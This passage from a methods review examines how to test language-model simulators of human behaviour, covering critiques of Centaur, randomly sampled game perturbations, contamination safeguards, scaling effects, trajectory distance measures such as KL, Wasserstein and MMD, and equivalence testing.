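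In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best and altered the transcripts in three ways. They deleted the instructions but kept the trial-by-trial record, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions.

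The result with the false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The participant in the record did not always press J, so a good predictor of that participant should ignore the instruction. The cognitive models are also a weak baseline, since they don't take instructions as input. Centaur's accuracy was significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it made some use of the context.

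Liu and Ding's four tasks were all familiar to Centaur, so their study did not address how well it does in scenarios it hadn't encountered, as Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* pointed out. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the criticism does not refute the broader research programme but does shift the burden of proof. A later result on Psych-201 from Centaur's developers is evidence that Centaur can transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't show which information Centaur uses.

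Oh and Gobet ran a wider test of the choice-history explanation, with 27 experiments and eight of their own models, though not Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when part of the transcript is missing:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Here k is the number of response options, and ln k is the score for random guessing, which is 0.69 with two options. If the model scores 0.44 on the full transcript and 0.48 without instructions, its advantage over guessing falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so R is 0.21/0.25 = 0.84.

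That is the average value Oh and Gobet found when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with placeholders such as "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choice history and a minimal list of options, it was −0.26. Choice history alone therefore can't account for these models' accuracy. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered transcripts look like nothing in the training data. A model trained from the start on choice histories might do better, so the experiment shows what these models use but doesn't measure how much information the histories contain.

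In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials. In a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carries no information, and the models' predictions hardly changed. In a task where each offer depends on the previous answer, the predictions changed, as they should.

The small effect of removing the instructions matters when choosing perturbations. In most experiments, the record of trials soon shows what the task is, but people can learn of some perturbations only from words. If a notice tells players at trial 50 that the machines have just swapped, they can change machines at once. A simulator that responds to payoffs but ignores instructions will change only after several losses, so it could pass every test with an unannounced swap and still fail when the swap is announced.

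### Unseen conditions and unseen studies

The clearest comparison between degrees of novelty comes from survey experiments. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments from an American research programme that uses nationally representative samples. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B (2024) and Qwen2.5-14B (2024) to predict a person's answer from demographic details, the experimental condition and the question, and called the resulting models SOCRATES.

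Kolluri and colleagues rescaled all answers to a range of 0 to 1 and measured the Wasserstein distance between human and simulated answers for each condition and question. When other conditions of the same study were in the training data, fine-tuning improved the match on unseen conditions by 71%. It improved the match on unseen questions by 49%. On entirely unseen studies, the Qwen version improved by 26% and came 13% closer to the human answers than GPT-4o (2024) did.

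These percentages are improvements over a language model without fine-tuning, so they don't show how closely SOCRATES matched people. One would expect the drop from 71% to 26% if much of the gain came from learning how a study's participants tend to answer its questions, whatever the condition. The copying simulator in the news-article example would also achieve that part of the gain. The 71% is somewhat encouraging for a team that wants to add a condition to its own experiment, but the 26% is more relevant to a team planning a new experiment.

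Newer models may do better on unseen studies. Chiron, for example, correctly predicted the direction of 90.5% of the effects that Ye and colleagues checked in studies outside its training set. This tests the relational grade but doesn't show whether the predicted effects were the right size.

Economists have shown that a model can predict a missing condition if theory connects it to differences already in the data. In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a model of schooling decisions in rural Mexico, where the government had randomly assigned villages to a programme that paid families to keep their children in school. They fitted the model without data on how the subsidised households behaved. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, so a subsidy for attendance works much like a cut in that wage, and children's wages already varied in the data. This assumes that families weigh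 a subsidy in the same way as lost wages. Todd and Wolpin tested the assumption by comparing the model's predictions with data from the held-out villages, and the predicted effects of the subsidy broadly matched the experimental results.

### Drawing perturbations at random

A test on a single new cover story or subsidy samples only one perturbation. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) addressed this by generating a large population of games and drawing the test games from it at random.

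Manning and Horton started from an existing game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning. They wrote prompts describing different levels and looked for the mixture that made GPT-4o's answers match the original human data, which had fewer than 200 observations.

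A second mixture, built for comparison from prompts that told the model to pick a particular number, reproduced the human data perfectly. But on two variants of the game with different payoffs, it did worse than GPT-4o with no special prompt, whereas the mixture of reasoning levels did better.

The main test varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it and other features, which gave 883,320 games. In some, the players' interests coincide, while in others one player's gain is the other's loss. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. They had built the simulated players months earlier, and recorded the simulated answers and preregistered the analysis before collecting any human data. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or about three people per game.

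For a game x, the advantage of one model over another is

$$\Lambda(x) = E\big[\log P_1(y \mid x) - \log P_2(y \mid x)\big],$$

where y is a human choice and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models gave it. Averaged over games and converted back from logarithms, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as plain GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Against the cognitive hierarchy model, a standard model of limited strategic reasoning, it was 1.48, but Manning and Horton added that comparison after the preregistration.

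Compared with random guessing, however, the ratio was only 1.22, so plain GPT-4o, Nash equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model all did worse than guessing on average, even though their predictions included a sizeable share of random play. The simulated players' advantage is reliable, but it is partly because these baselines predicted poorly.

Manning and Horton also worked out how precise such an average is. With n randomly drawn games and m people per game, its variance is approximately

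$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}[\Lambda(x)] + \frac{V}{m}\right),$$

where V is the average variance between people's choices within a game, measured on the same logarithmic scale. More games reduce both terms, while more people per game reduce only the second. For a fixed budget of 4,500 people, 1,500 games with three players each therefore give a more precise average than 45 games with 100 players each.

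The functional-equivalence criterion depends on the worst perturbation, so an average is not enough to test it. Three people per game are far too few to show which games the simulator gets badly wrong. A sensible compromise is to test many perturbations with a few people each to estimate the average, and then collect large samples for the ones where failure seems likely or harmful. Any conclusion applies only to the population of games that the rules generate, so a random sample of them doesn't support claims about auctions or bargaining.

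### Tests that a language model cannot have read

Random sampling doesn't help if the answers are already in the language model's training text. Manning and Horton consider it impossible in practice to guarantee that test data played no part in building the model, even when the model's parameters are public. Several methods come close to guaranteeing this, but each has a weakness.

One way to guard against a model directly recalling the results is to use experiments whose results are still unpublished. This works only until the results are published, so researchers can't rely on the same data to test next year's models. Another way is to choose studies published after the model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends. This avoids the expense of new experiments because the human data already exist. But a paper from 2026 may have circulated as a draft in 2024, and a developer may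 train a later version of the model on newer text.

Newly generated tasks, such as the 883,320 games, have no published results for the model to recall, but they can resemble a famous experiment closely enough that the model repeats that experiment's result. If the generator changes the payoffs, the repeated answer will often be wrong, so recall is less likely to inflate the model's score. If the population includes a few known games, random sampling keeps their weight in the test proportional to their share of the population.

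Preregistered predictions guard against overfitting by the researchers as well as by the model. The team records the model version, the prompt and the simulated responses before it collects human data, so it can't try prompts until one fits. Manning and Horton give the example of a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split $20 with another. An instruction to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might reproduce the human offers exactly, but would make no sense with only $5 to share. Splitting the $20 data into training and test halves wouldn't expose the problem, because the prompt fits both halves.

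If a study is already public, comparing the simulator with its base model still offers some protection against memorization. Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama, so both were pretrained on the same text. Results memorized in pretraining therefore can't by themselves explain why Centaur predicts better than Llama, although fine-tuning might make it easier for the model to use them.

### Perturbations on which rival models disagree

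Even an entirely new perturbation is a poor test if every plausible model predicts the same response to it. Before collecting human data, researchers can run the rival models on many candidate perturbations and pick those where the predictions differ most.

Cipresso's measure Δ can't guide this choice as it stands, because nearly identical parameter values normally bring it down to zero. A usable version considers only pairs that differ by at least a stated amount κ:

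$$\Delta_\kappa(\Pi) = \inf_{d(\theta_1, \theta_2) \,\ge\, \kappa}\; \sup_{u \in \Pi}\; D\big(P_{\theta_1}(\cdot \mid u),\, P_{\theta_2}(\cdot \mid u)\big),$$

where d measures how far apart two parameter values are. The choice of κ states which differences matter to the researchers.

Suppose they want to distinguish a learning rate of 0.2 from one of 0.05. By trial 50 of the slot-machine game, both learners value machine A at about 0.8. Without a swap, their values stay there on average, so the rest of the session hardly separates them. After a swap, the average value of A following n further plays is

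$$0.2 + 0.6\,(1 - \alpha)^n.$$

The gap between the two learners is largest after nine plays, when the fast learner values A at 0.28 and the slow one at 0.58. If the machines paid out on 55% and 45% of plays instead of 80% and 20%, the same swap would produce a gap of only 0.05, a sixth as large. A gap in values has little effect on a learner that chooses almost at random, so researchers would simulate many sessions of each learner to find out how far their choices differ.

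Distance between parameters is a poor way to compare neural networks. Reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, changes its parameters a great deal but not its behaviour, so Δ would again be zero. It is better to compare the networks' predictions, or to draw up a short list of named rivals. For example, the two mixtures of prompts for GPT-4o both fit the original game, but the prompts with the instruction to pick a number between 11 and 20 fail in a version with numbers from 1 to 10.

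Perturbations chosen in this way are good for rejecting models, but they are deliberately harder than usual, so a random sample gives a better estimate of typical error. Cipresso also suggests perturbations that adapt to the participant's behaviour during the session. For example, a program might swap the machines as soon as a player settles on one. Human and simulated players would then face swaps at different times, so a fair comparison would give both the same swapping rule rather than the same sequence of payoffs.

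### Do larger models simulate people better?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that simulators improve steadily with the size of the underlying language model on many tasks, but not all. Where they do, a larger model might be enough to fix a failure on a new perturbation.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 language models of different sizes, trained with different amounts of computation. More computation improved predictions of choices in Psych-101, answers to the World Values Survey, and later answers in a long-running American panel study. The paper then used 35 larger models, of up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate the effect of further scaling. On one learning task, raising accuracy from 72% to 90% would take about 40 times as much computation. In the panel study, a gain of five percentage points would take over 1,000 times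 as much. Both figures assume that the trend continues well beyond the tested range.

For at least a third of the behavioural tasks, Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve performance. The four tasks that improved most reliably are all bandits with independent payoffs that do not change. Progress was weaker for bandits with related or changing payoffs, for some attitudes to risk, and for studies of unusual populations such as people with amnesia. The swap at trial 50 also introduces changing payoffs. Even after fine-tuning, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were not significantly better than much smaller ones on four of the five difficult tasks that Ziems and colleagues selected.

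Model size seems to matter most when the experiment is new. Oh and Gobet estimated how much a tenfold increase in size improves a model's score after fine-tuning on Psych-101. For new people in familiar experiments, the improvement was 0.014 for Qwen3 (2025) models and 0.026 for Llama-3 (2024) models. For unfamiliar experiments, it was 0.104 and 0.172. A team that chose its model by testing on new people could easily conclude that a small one is good enough, and discover the difference only when it tried to predict a new experiment.

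These studies tested base models, which have only learned to predict text, or models fine-tuned directly from them. Commercial assistants are also post-trained to follow instructions and reason correctly. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison on Psych-201. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but this can't fully explain the drop, because their most probable answer also matched people less often.

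The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations for instruction-following versions of Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Centaur's gain on unfamiliar tasks shows that further training can also make a model more human-like, if it trains on human behaviour. But researchers can't always start from the base model, because the larger base versions of the latest Qwen generations are not available.

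## How should human and simulated trajectories be compared?

Researchers should compare whole trajectories, because two groups can make each choice in the same proportions at every step and still behave very differently. Suppose two groups of people each make four choices between A and B. In the first group, half the people choose AAAA and half choose BBBB. In the second, everyone makes each choice by flipping a fair coin. About half of each group chooses A at every step, so a chart of that share over time would look nearly the same for both.

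Four choices allow 16 sequences. The loyal group produces AAAA and BBBB with probability 1/2 each and never produces the other 14, while the coin-flippers produce all 16 with probability 1/16 each. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(2\left|\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{16}\right| + 14\left|0-\frac{1}{16}\right|\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{14}{16}+\frac{14}{16}\right) = 0.875$$

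This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no sequence in common. With ten choices instead of four, the distance would be 0.998. If A and B were phone companies, a simulator that modelled loyal customers as coin flips would forecast each company's market share correctly but be completely wrong about how many customers leave.

### Log-likelihood and Kullback–Leibler divergence

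Log-likelihood, the usual score for next-step prediction, does cover whole trajectories. A model's probability for a sequence is the product of its probabilities for the individual choices, so its losses at each step of a person's real history add up to its loss on the whole sequence. Averaged over people, that loss is

$$E_{P_B}[-\ln P_M(y)] = H(P_B) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, P_M), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P_B \,\|\, P_M) = \sum_y P_B(y)\ln\frac{P_B(y)}{P_M(y)}.$$

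The entropy H measures how unpredictable people are even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead. Using a coin-flipping model to predict the loyal group gives a divergence of ln 8, or about 2.08. Using a model of the loyal group to predict the coin-flippers gives an infinite divergence, because that model assigns zero probability to 14 sequences that the coin-flippers produce.

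The entropy of people's behaviour is the same whichever model is tested, so log-likelihood can rank models. But researchers rarely know this entropy, so they can't tell from the score how far the best model is from people. Averaging over steps can also make a large error look small. The repetition model, which repeats the previous choice 98% of the time, scored only 0.06 per step on the player who left machine A after trial 53. If every player behaved like that one, the model would produce their sequence in 0.14% of its free runs, and the total variation distance would be 0.9986.

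Some researchers apply the score in reverse, fitting a model to people and then measuring how much probability it assigns to the simulator's choices. The average loss is H(P_M) + D_KL(P_M ‖ P_B), which a simulator can reduce just by becoming more predictable. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in the N-back task, in which participants see a series of items and report whether each one matches the item N positions earlier. A program that always answered "non-match" scored as more human-like than real people, with a mean log-likelihood of −0.249 against their −0.458.

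The KL divergence doesn't reward predictability in this way. It was 0.249 for the "non-match" program and between 0.042 and 0.197 for agents that had a memory and ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash (both 2026). But Cao and colleagues needed the agents' choice probabilities to calculate it, and GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) did not return any.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. In the four-choice example, that event is "the person makes the same choice four times", which has probability 1 in the loyal group and 1/8 among the coin-flippers. If the distance is 0.05, the simulator's forecast of how often something happens can be off by at most five percentage points.

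The main weakness of this distance is that it treats near misses as complete misses. If every real player switches machines at trial 54 and every simulated player switches at trial 55, the distance is 1, the same as if the simulated players never switched.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance gives credit for near misses. Imagine pairing every human trajectory with a simulated one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. In symbols,

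$$W_p(P_B, P_M) = \Big(\inf\, E\big[d(Y, Y')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the infimum is over all ways of pairing human trajectories Y with simulated trajectories Y′, and d is the ground distance, a rule for how far apart two trajectories are. If d counts the trials on which two players chose differently, a switch that comes one trial late costs 1, and one that never comes costs 47. For the loyal group and the coin-flippers, the distance with p = 1 is 1.25 choices out of four.

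When the outcome is a single number with a Gaussian distribution in both groups, the distance with p = 2 has a closed form:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{(\mu_B-\mu_M)^2 + (\sigma_B-\sigma_M)^2}$$

Suppose people exercise for a mean of 20 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A simulator with the right mean but a standard deviation of 4 is at a distance of 6 minutes from the human data, and so is one with the right standard deviation but a mean of 26. The distance doesn't show which error a simulator makes, so researchers should report the mean and standard deviation alongside it.

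*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on data from economic games and a personality survey. It reported the mean and spread of answers for the seven models that ranked in the top five at either predicting individuals or matching distributions. Averaged over nine tasks, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's answers (July 2026) was 53% of the human figure, and that of Centaur's (2025) was 93%. Claude Opus 5 was closer to the human mean, with an error of 0.26 human standard deviations compared with 0.38 for Centaur. The Gaussian formula, used as a rough guide, gives distances of 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.39 for Centaur. At predicting individuals, Claude Opus 5 ranked first and Centaur eighteenth. At matching distributions, Centaur ranked second and Claude Opus 5 third.

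Huang and colleagues also resampled the human answers to estimate the distance that chance alone would produce. The best model's distance was on average 4.6 times as large. Without such a reference, it's hard to tell whether a Wasserstein distance of, for example, 0.34 on a five-point scale is good or bad.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two trajectories are. It compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups:

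$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(X,X')] + E[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,E[k(X,Y)],$$

where X and X′ are independent human trajectories and Y and Y′ independent simulated ones. If the groups have the same distribution, the three terms cancel. With n human and m simulated trajectories, the standard unbiased estimate, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it, is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \ne j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

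This needs only samples, so it also works for a language model that doesn't return probabilities.

The result depends heavily on the kernel. Code A as 1 and B as 0, and let the kernel multiply two sequences entry by entry and add up the products. The MMD then compares only the average choice at each step, so it is exactly zero for the loyal group and the coin-flippers. As *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes, this can't happen with what statisticians call a characteristic kernel. A common example is the Gaussian kernel,

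$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

but its bandwidth σ still matters. In the four-choice example, the squared MMD is 0.15 with σ = 1 and 0.00004 with σ = 10. With such a wide bandwidth all sequences look nearly alike, and a realistic sample would not reveal the difference. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes the usual choice, which is to set σ to the median distance between all pairs in the data. That is a sensible default, but if a perturbation affects five trials out of 100, the median mostly reflects the other 95.

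### Classifiers and summary statistics

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell human trajectories from simulated ones and test it on trajectories it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. For the loyal group and the coin-flippers, this is 93.75%, which a classifier achieves by labelling a trajectory "loyal" whenever all four choices are the same.

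A classifier trained to tell human trajectories from simulated ones can find differences that nobody thought to measure, but its accuracy is easy to misread. Accuracy near 50% may mean that the trajectories are alike, or that the classifier is weak or had too little data. Accuracy near 99% may come from a trivial cue, such as typing errors that only real people make, so researchers need to remove such cues or find out which features the classifier uses.

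Summary statistics, such as the number of switches or the trial at which a player leaves machine A, are much easier to interpret. In the four-choice example, the average number of switches is 0 in the loyal group and 1.5 among the coin-flippers. Cao and colleagues used such a count to check an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. On a two-stage choice task, the agent had a better log-likelihood score than real people, but it repeated its first-stage choice 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% in simulations from a network trained on human data. However, summary statistics cover only the differences somebody chose to look for.

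### What changes with long trajectories

A session of 100 choices between two machines has about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so two people will almost never produce the same one, and the total variation distance between raw samples is nearly useless. For example, if two groups of 100 people flip fair coins, the true distance between their distributions is zero, but the distance between the samples will average about 0.22 after four flips per person and about 0.91 after ten.

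Wasserstein distances also take a lot of data to estimate. If trajectories vary freely in d > 2 dimensions, the error of an estimate from n trajectories typically shrinks only as n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many trajectories. The error of the MMD shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, but a test based on it can still lose sensitivity in high dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this loss.

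Researchers can reduce the dimension by summarising each trajectory or cutting it into short windows. Windows provide many more data points, but those from the same person aren't independent, so 10,000 windows from five people are still a sample of five people. Windows also can't show patterns longer than the window length. If each window contained only one choice, the loyal group and the coin-flippers would look identical again.

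Distance measures vary in how much they penalise differences in timing, so the choice of measure needs care. A player who chooses ABABAB and one who chooses BABABA differ on all six trials, so a trial-by-trial count puts them as far apart as possible, although both alternate. An edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions, puts them two steps apart. Dynamic time warping goes further and lets parts of a trajectory stretch or shrink without penalty. A player who leaves machine A at trial 54 and one who leaves at trial 90 are then at distance zero, even though the perturbation may be meant to test how quickly players react.

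Choosing a ground distance or kernel is a judgement about which differences matter. If a customer cancels a contract in the last message of a 20-message conversation, a measure that weights all messages equally gives the cancellation a twentieth of the weight, even though the company may care about little else.

### Navigation, office days and survey answers

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, used the MMD to compare video-game characters with people. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, a scripted agent and two people collected tokens in the same 40 randomly generated mazes. Colbert and Saeedi cut the routes into windows of 4 to 32 time steps, shifted every window to start at the same point and computed the MMD on repeated subsamples. They converted the results into a similarity score. With the setting they used, identical distributions score about 90%.

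The two people scored 69% to 79% against each other, depending on the window length. The trained agent scored 74% to 78% against both people together, and the scripted agent scored 0%. The method therefore distinguished the scripted agent from the people, but by this measure the trained agent was about as similar to them as they were to each other. The human scores are only a rough reference because they come from two players. The windows were at most 32 steps long, while the longest human sessions lasted 7,600 and 10,900 steps, so the comparison can't show whether the agent plans its route as people do.

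Colbert and Saeedi also applied the test to two agents from an earlier study, in which 60 human assessors had judged one agent more human-like than the other 78% of the time. The test ranked them in the same order, with scores of about 20% and 8%. This is only modest support for the test, because a random ranking of two agents would agree half the time. The score also depends on the size of the subsamples, which was 1,000 in the maze and 250 here, so scores from the two experiments aren't comparable. Colbert and Saeedi made their test less sensitive because an earlier version nearly always returned a p-value of 0. With enough data, any test of exact equality will reject even a slightly imperfect simulator, so judging a simulator also requires deciding how much error to tolerate.

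*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* shows what a single measure can miss over a whole day. It uses 43 hours of video from a shared office, labelled with six activities such as computer work and conversation, and simulates the five people observed most. Some simulations give a language model a description of the person. Others choose activities using statistics from that person's real days, such as how often a meal follows a conversation. The results are averages over Llama 3.3 70B (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026). The Jensen–Shannon divergence in the table is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that is always finite.

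| Simulation | Divergence in time per activity | Divergence in next activity | Switches per day, compared with 26.7 in reality | Variation between a person's days (real: 0.097) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns only | 0.21 | 0.36 | −13.0 | 0.058 |
| Description inferred from real days | 0.19 | 0.31 | −15.0 | 0.064 |
| Statistics from real days | 0.010 | 0.107 | +38.0 | 0.018 |

The statistical version was by far the best at dividing up the day, but it produced more than twice the real number of switches, by far the worst result of any version. It also made a person's days too similar to one another. It would be useful for estimating how much office space people need, but not for studying interruptions at work.

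The statistics came from the same days used for the comparison, which favours the statistical version. In a smaller check that held out one day at a time, the statistical version's divergence in time per activity rose to 0.071, still well below the 0.28 to 0.30 of the simulations without statistics. The average of a person's other days scored 0.065, so there was little room for improvement on this measure. But the held-out days were ordinary days in the same office, and the paper warns that a simulator matched to observed sequences may fail when conditions change.

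SimBench is much broader but doesn't use trajectories at all. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, brought together 20 datasets of multiple-choice answers and tested 45 language models on them. They preferred total variation to the KL divergence because it stays finite when a model gives no probability to an answer that people choose. For question i, the score is

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P_i, Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D} \text{TV}(P_j, U_j)}\right),$$

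where P is the distribution of human answers, Q the model's prediction, U a uniform guess and D the dataset that contains the question. A perfect prediction scores 100. The formula divides by the dataset's average because a separate baseline for each question would be zero wherever people split evenly. As a result, a uniform guess scores 0 over a whole dataset but 100 on a question where people split evenly, so scores for single questions mean little.

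The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), averaged 40.8 across tasks, and ten of the 45 models averaged below zero. Scores varied widely between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on a set of American opinion questions but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. These models are much less capable than those of late 2026, but newer models tested on BehaviorBench still don't closely match the human distributions.

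Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SimBench leaves out interactions over several turns and changes in behaviour over time. They also excluded some well-known collections of experiments, including the Many Labs replication projects, because the treatment conditions were too complex. Total variation ignores the order of the answers, so when the true answer is "agree", it penalises a prediction of "strongly agree" as much as one of "strongly disagree". Most importantly for a perturbation test, Hu and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, rather than to answer as individuals. The same models did far worse when their own answer probabilities served as the prediction. A good SimBench score therefore shows that a model can describe a population's behaviour, which is easier than generating it.

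### Can human judges replace a measure?

Many studies ask people to tell real transcripts from simulated ones. If the judges can't, that rules out gross flaws such as robotic phrasing or impossible moves. This may be enough evidence for the developer of a game character that only needs to seem human. But the judges are a kind of classifier, and they may fail only because they were inattentive or too few. With 20 judgements, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 22 percentage points.

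Judges who see one transcript at a time also can't detect when a simulator produces plausible transcripts in the wrong proportions. Suppose a company raises its price, and 30% of real customers cancel but only 5% of simulated ones do. A customer who cancels and one who stays can both sound human. Even an ideal judge who knew both percentages could identify the source of a single transcript only 62.5% of the time. A judge who didn't know them could only guess, even though the simulator has badly underestimated the effect of the price rise.

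Some automated versions of this test can also favour a simulator that has none of the variety of real people. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that repeatedly draws one human and one simulated response and checks which is more common among people. If 60% of people give the same answer and the simulator always gives it, the simulator ties in 60% of comparisons and wins the other 40%.

### Choosing a set of measures

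The measures should depend on the decision that the simulator will inform. A casino forecasting total play on a machine can ignore the order of choices and use the Wasserstein distance between human and simulated totals, in plays per customer. If the casino wants to know how quickly customers notice a change in payoffs, it needs the distribution of switching times and a measure that doesn't stretch time to align trajectories. A company testing an AI help desk might care most about how many customers give up, and after how many messages.

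The office study shows that no single number is enough. A reasonable minimum is a summary statistic tied directly to the decision, a distance between distributions of the main outcome, and one measure on whole trajectories. Researchers should calculate each separately for every perturbation and compare it with the value for two random halves of the human sample. They should also compare treatment effects directly, since small errors in two conditions can add up when one is subtracted from the other.

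Researchers can test these measures before relying on them by planting faults in the data, as some evaluators of user simulators already do. They split the human trajectories into two halves, damage one half in a known way and check whether each measure rises clearly above its value for the undamaged halves. They can shuffle each trial's choices among the players, which leaves the share choosing A at every trial unchanged but would turn the loyal group into coin-flippers. They can also delay every player's reaction to the swap by five trials, or replace some trajectories with copies of a typical one. For a perturbation test, the most important fault is to replace the sessions with a swap by sessions without one. If a measure barely changes after this replacement, it can't show whether a simulator responds to the swap at all.

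Planted faults should be about as large as the smallest error that would change the decision, because almost any measure will detect a gross error. Harmless changes, such as different spelling, are also worth planting, because they should not change a good measure's result. Planted faults cover only the errors that somebody has thought of. A classifier can help find others if researchers examine the trajectories it identifies most confidently.

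## How close is close enough?

A simulator is close enough if its error is too small to change the decision the simulator is used for. To show this, researchers must choose a tolerance δ that suits the decision and collect enough human data to rule out an error larger than δ. Finding no significant difference between the simulator and people isn't enough.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

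An ordinary significance test assumes that people and the simulator behave identically, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the data surprising. With few data, the test can miss even large differences. Suppose ten people play the slot-machine game in which the payoffs swap at trial 50. From then on they choose machine A on 35% of plays on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between players. A simulator, run so often that its own average is practically exact, chooses A on 50% of plays. The human average has a standard error of 25/√10, or about 8 points, so the 15-point gap is not statistically significant, and the simulator would "pass" because the study was small.

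With 10,000 people, the standard error falls to 0.25 points. A simulator's one-point error would then be statistically significant, although it would matter to few casinos.

### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the simulator's error is at least δ, rather than zero. We conclude equivalence only if the data rule out an error that large. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. Let E be the simulated average minus the human average.

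1. Choose δ before seeing the data, in the units of the outcome.
2. Estimate E and its standard error, SE.
3. Test whether E is below δ. At the 5% level and with a large sample, (E − δ)/SE has to be below −1.645.
4. Test whether E is above −δ. Here (E + δ)/SE has to be above 1.645.
5. Declare equivalence only if both tests succeed. The P value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

The risk of a false pass is at most 5% even with two tests, because the true error can't be both too high and too low, so at most one test can succeed wrongly. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) gives a shortcut, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for E lies entirely between −δ and δ.

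Suppose δ is 5 percentage points, and people choose A on 35% of plays while the simulator chooses it on 38%. With 900 people, the standard error is 0.83 points and the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4, so the simulator passes the equivalence test. An ordinary test would also find a significant difference, because the error is detectable even though it is smaller than the tolerance. With 100 people, the interval runs from −1.1 to 7.1. The difference is then not significant, but the simulator fails the equivalence test because its error could well be 6 or 7 points.

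More people are necessary if the target is a treatment effect, which is itself a difference between two averages. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) writes out the standard error for this case. With m simulated and n human responses in each condition, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_{M,1}^2 + s_{M,0}^2}{m} + \frac{s_{B,1}^2 + s_{B,0}^2}{n}},$$

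where the s² terms are the variances of the simulated (M) and human (B) responses with and without the intervention. Simulated responses are cheap, so a team can make the first fraction as small as it likes, but the second depends on how many people take part. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a tolerance of 5, a simulator can't pass with fewer than 136 people per condition, even if its measured error is exactly zero.

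### A rule that favours small samples

Cipresso's criterion for functional equivalence compares the true distributions of trajectories, which nobody can observe directly. For real samples, Cipresso proposes that a model pass if

$$\sup_{u \in \Pi^{\text{test}}} \hat{D}_{n,m}(u) \le \delta + \varepsilon_{n,m},$$

where D̂ is the discrepancy measured from n human and m simulated trajectories, and ε is an allowance for sampling uncertainty. Fewer data mean a larger ε, so a team can make its model more likely to pass by recruiting fewer people. An equivalence test adds the uncertainty to the measured discrepancy instead, and requires the upper confidence limit, D̂ + ε, to lie below δ.

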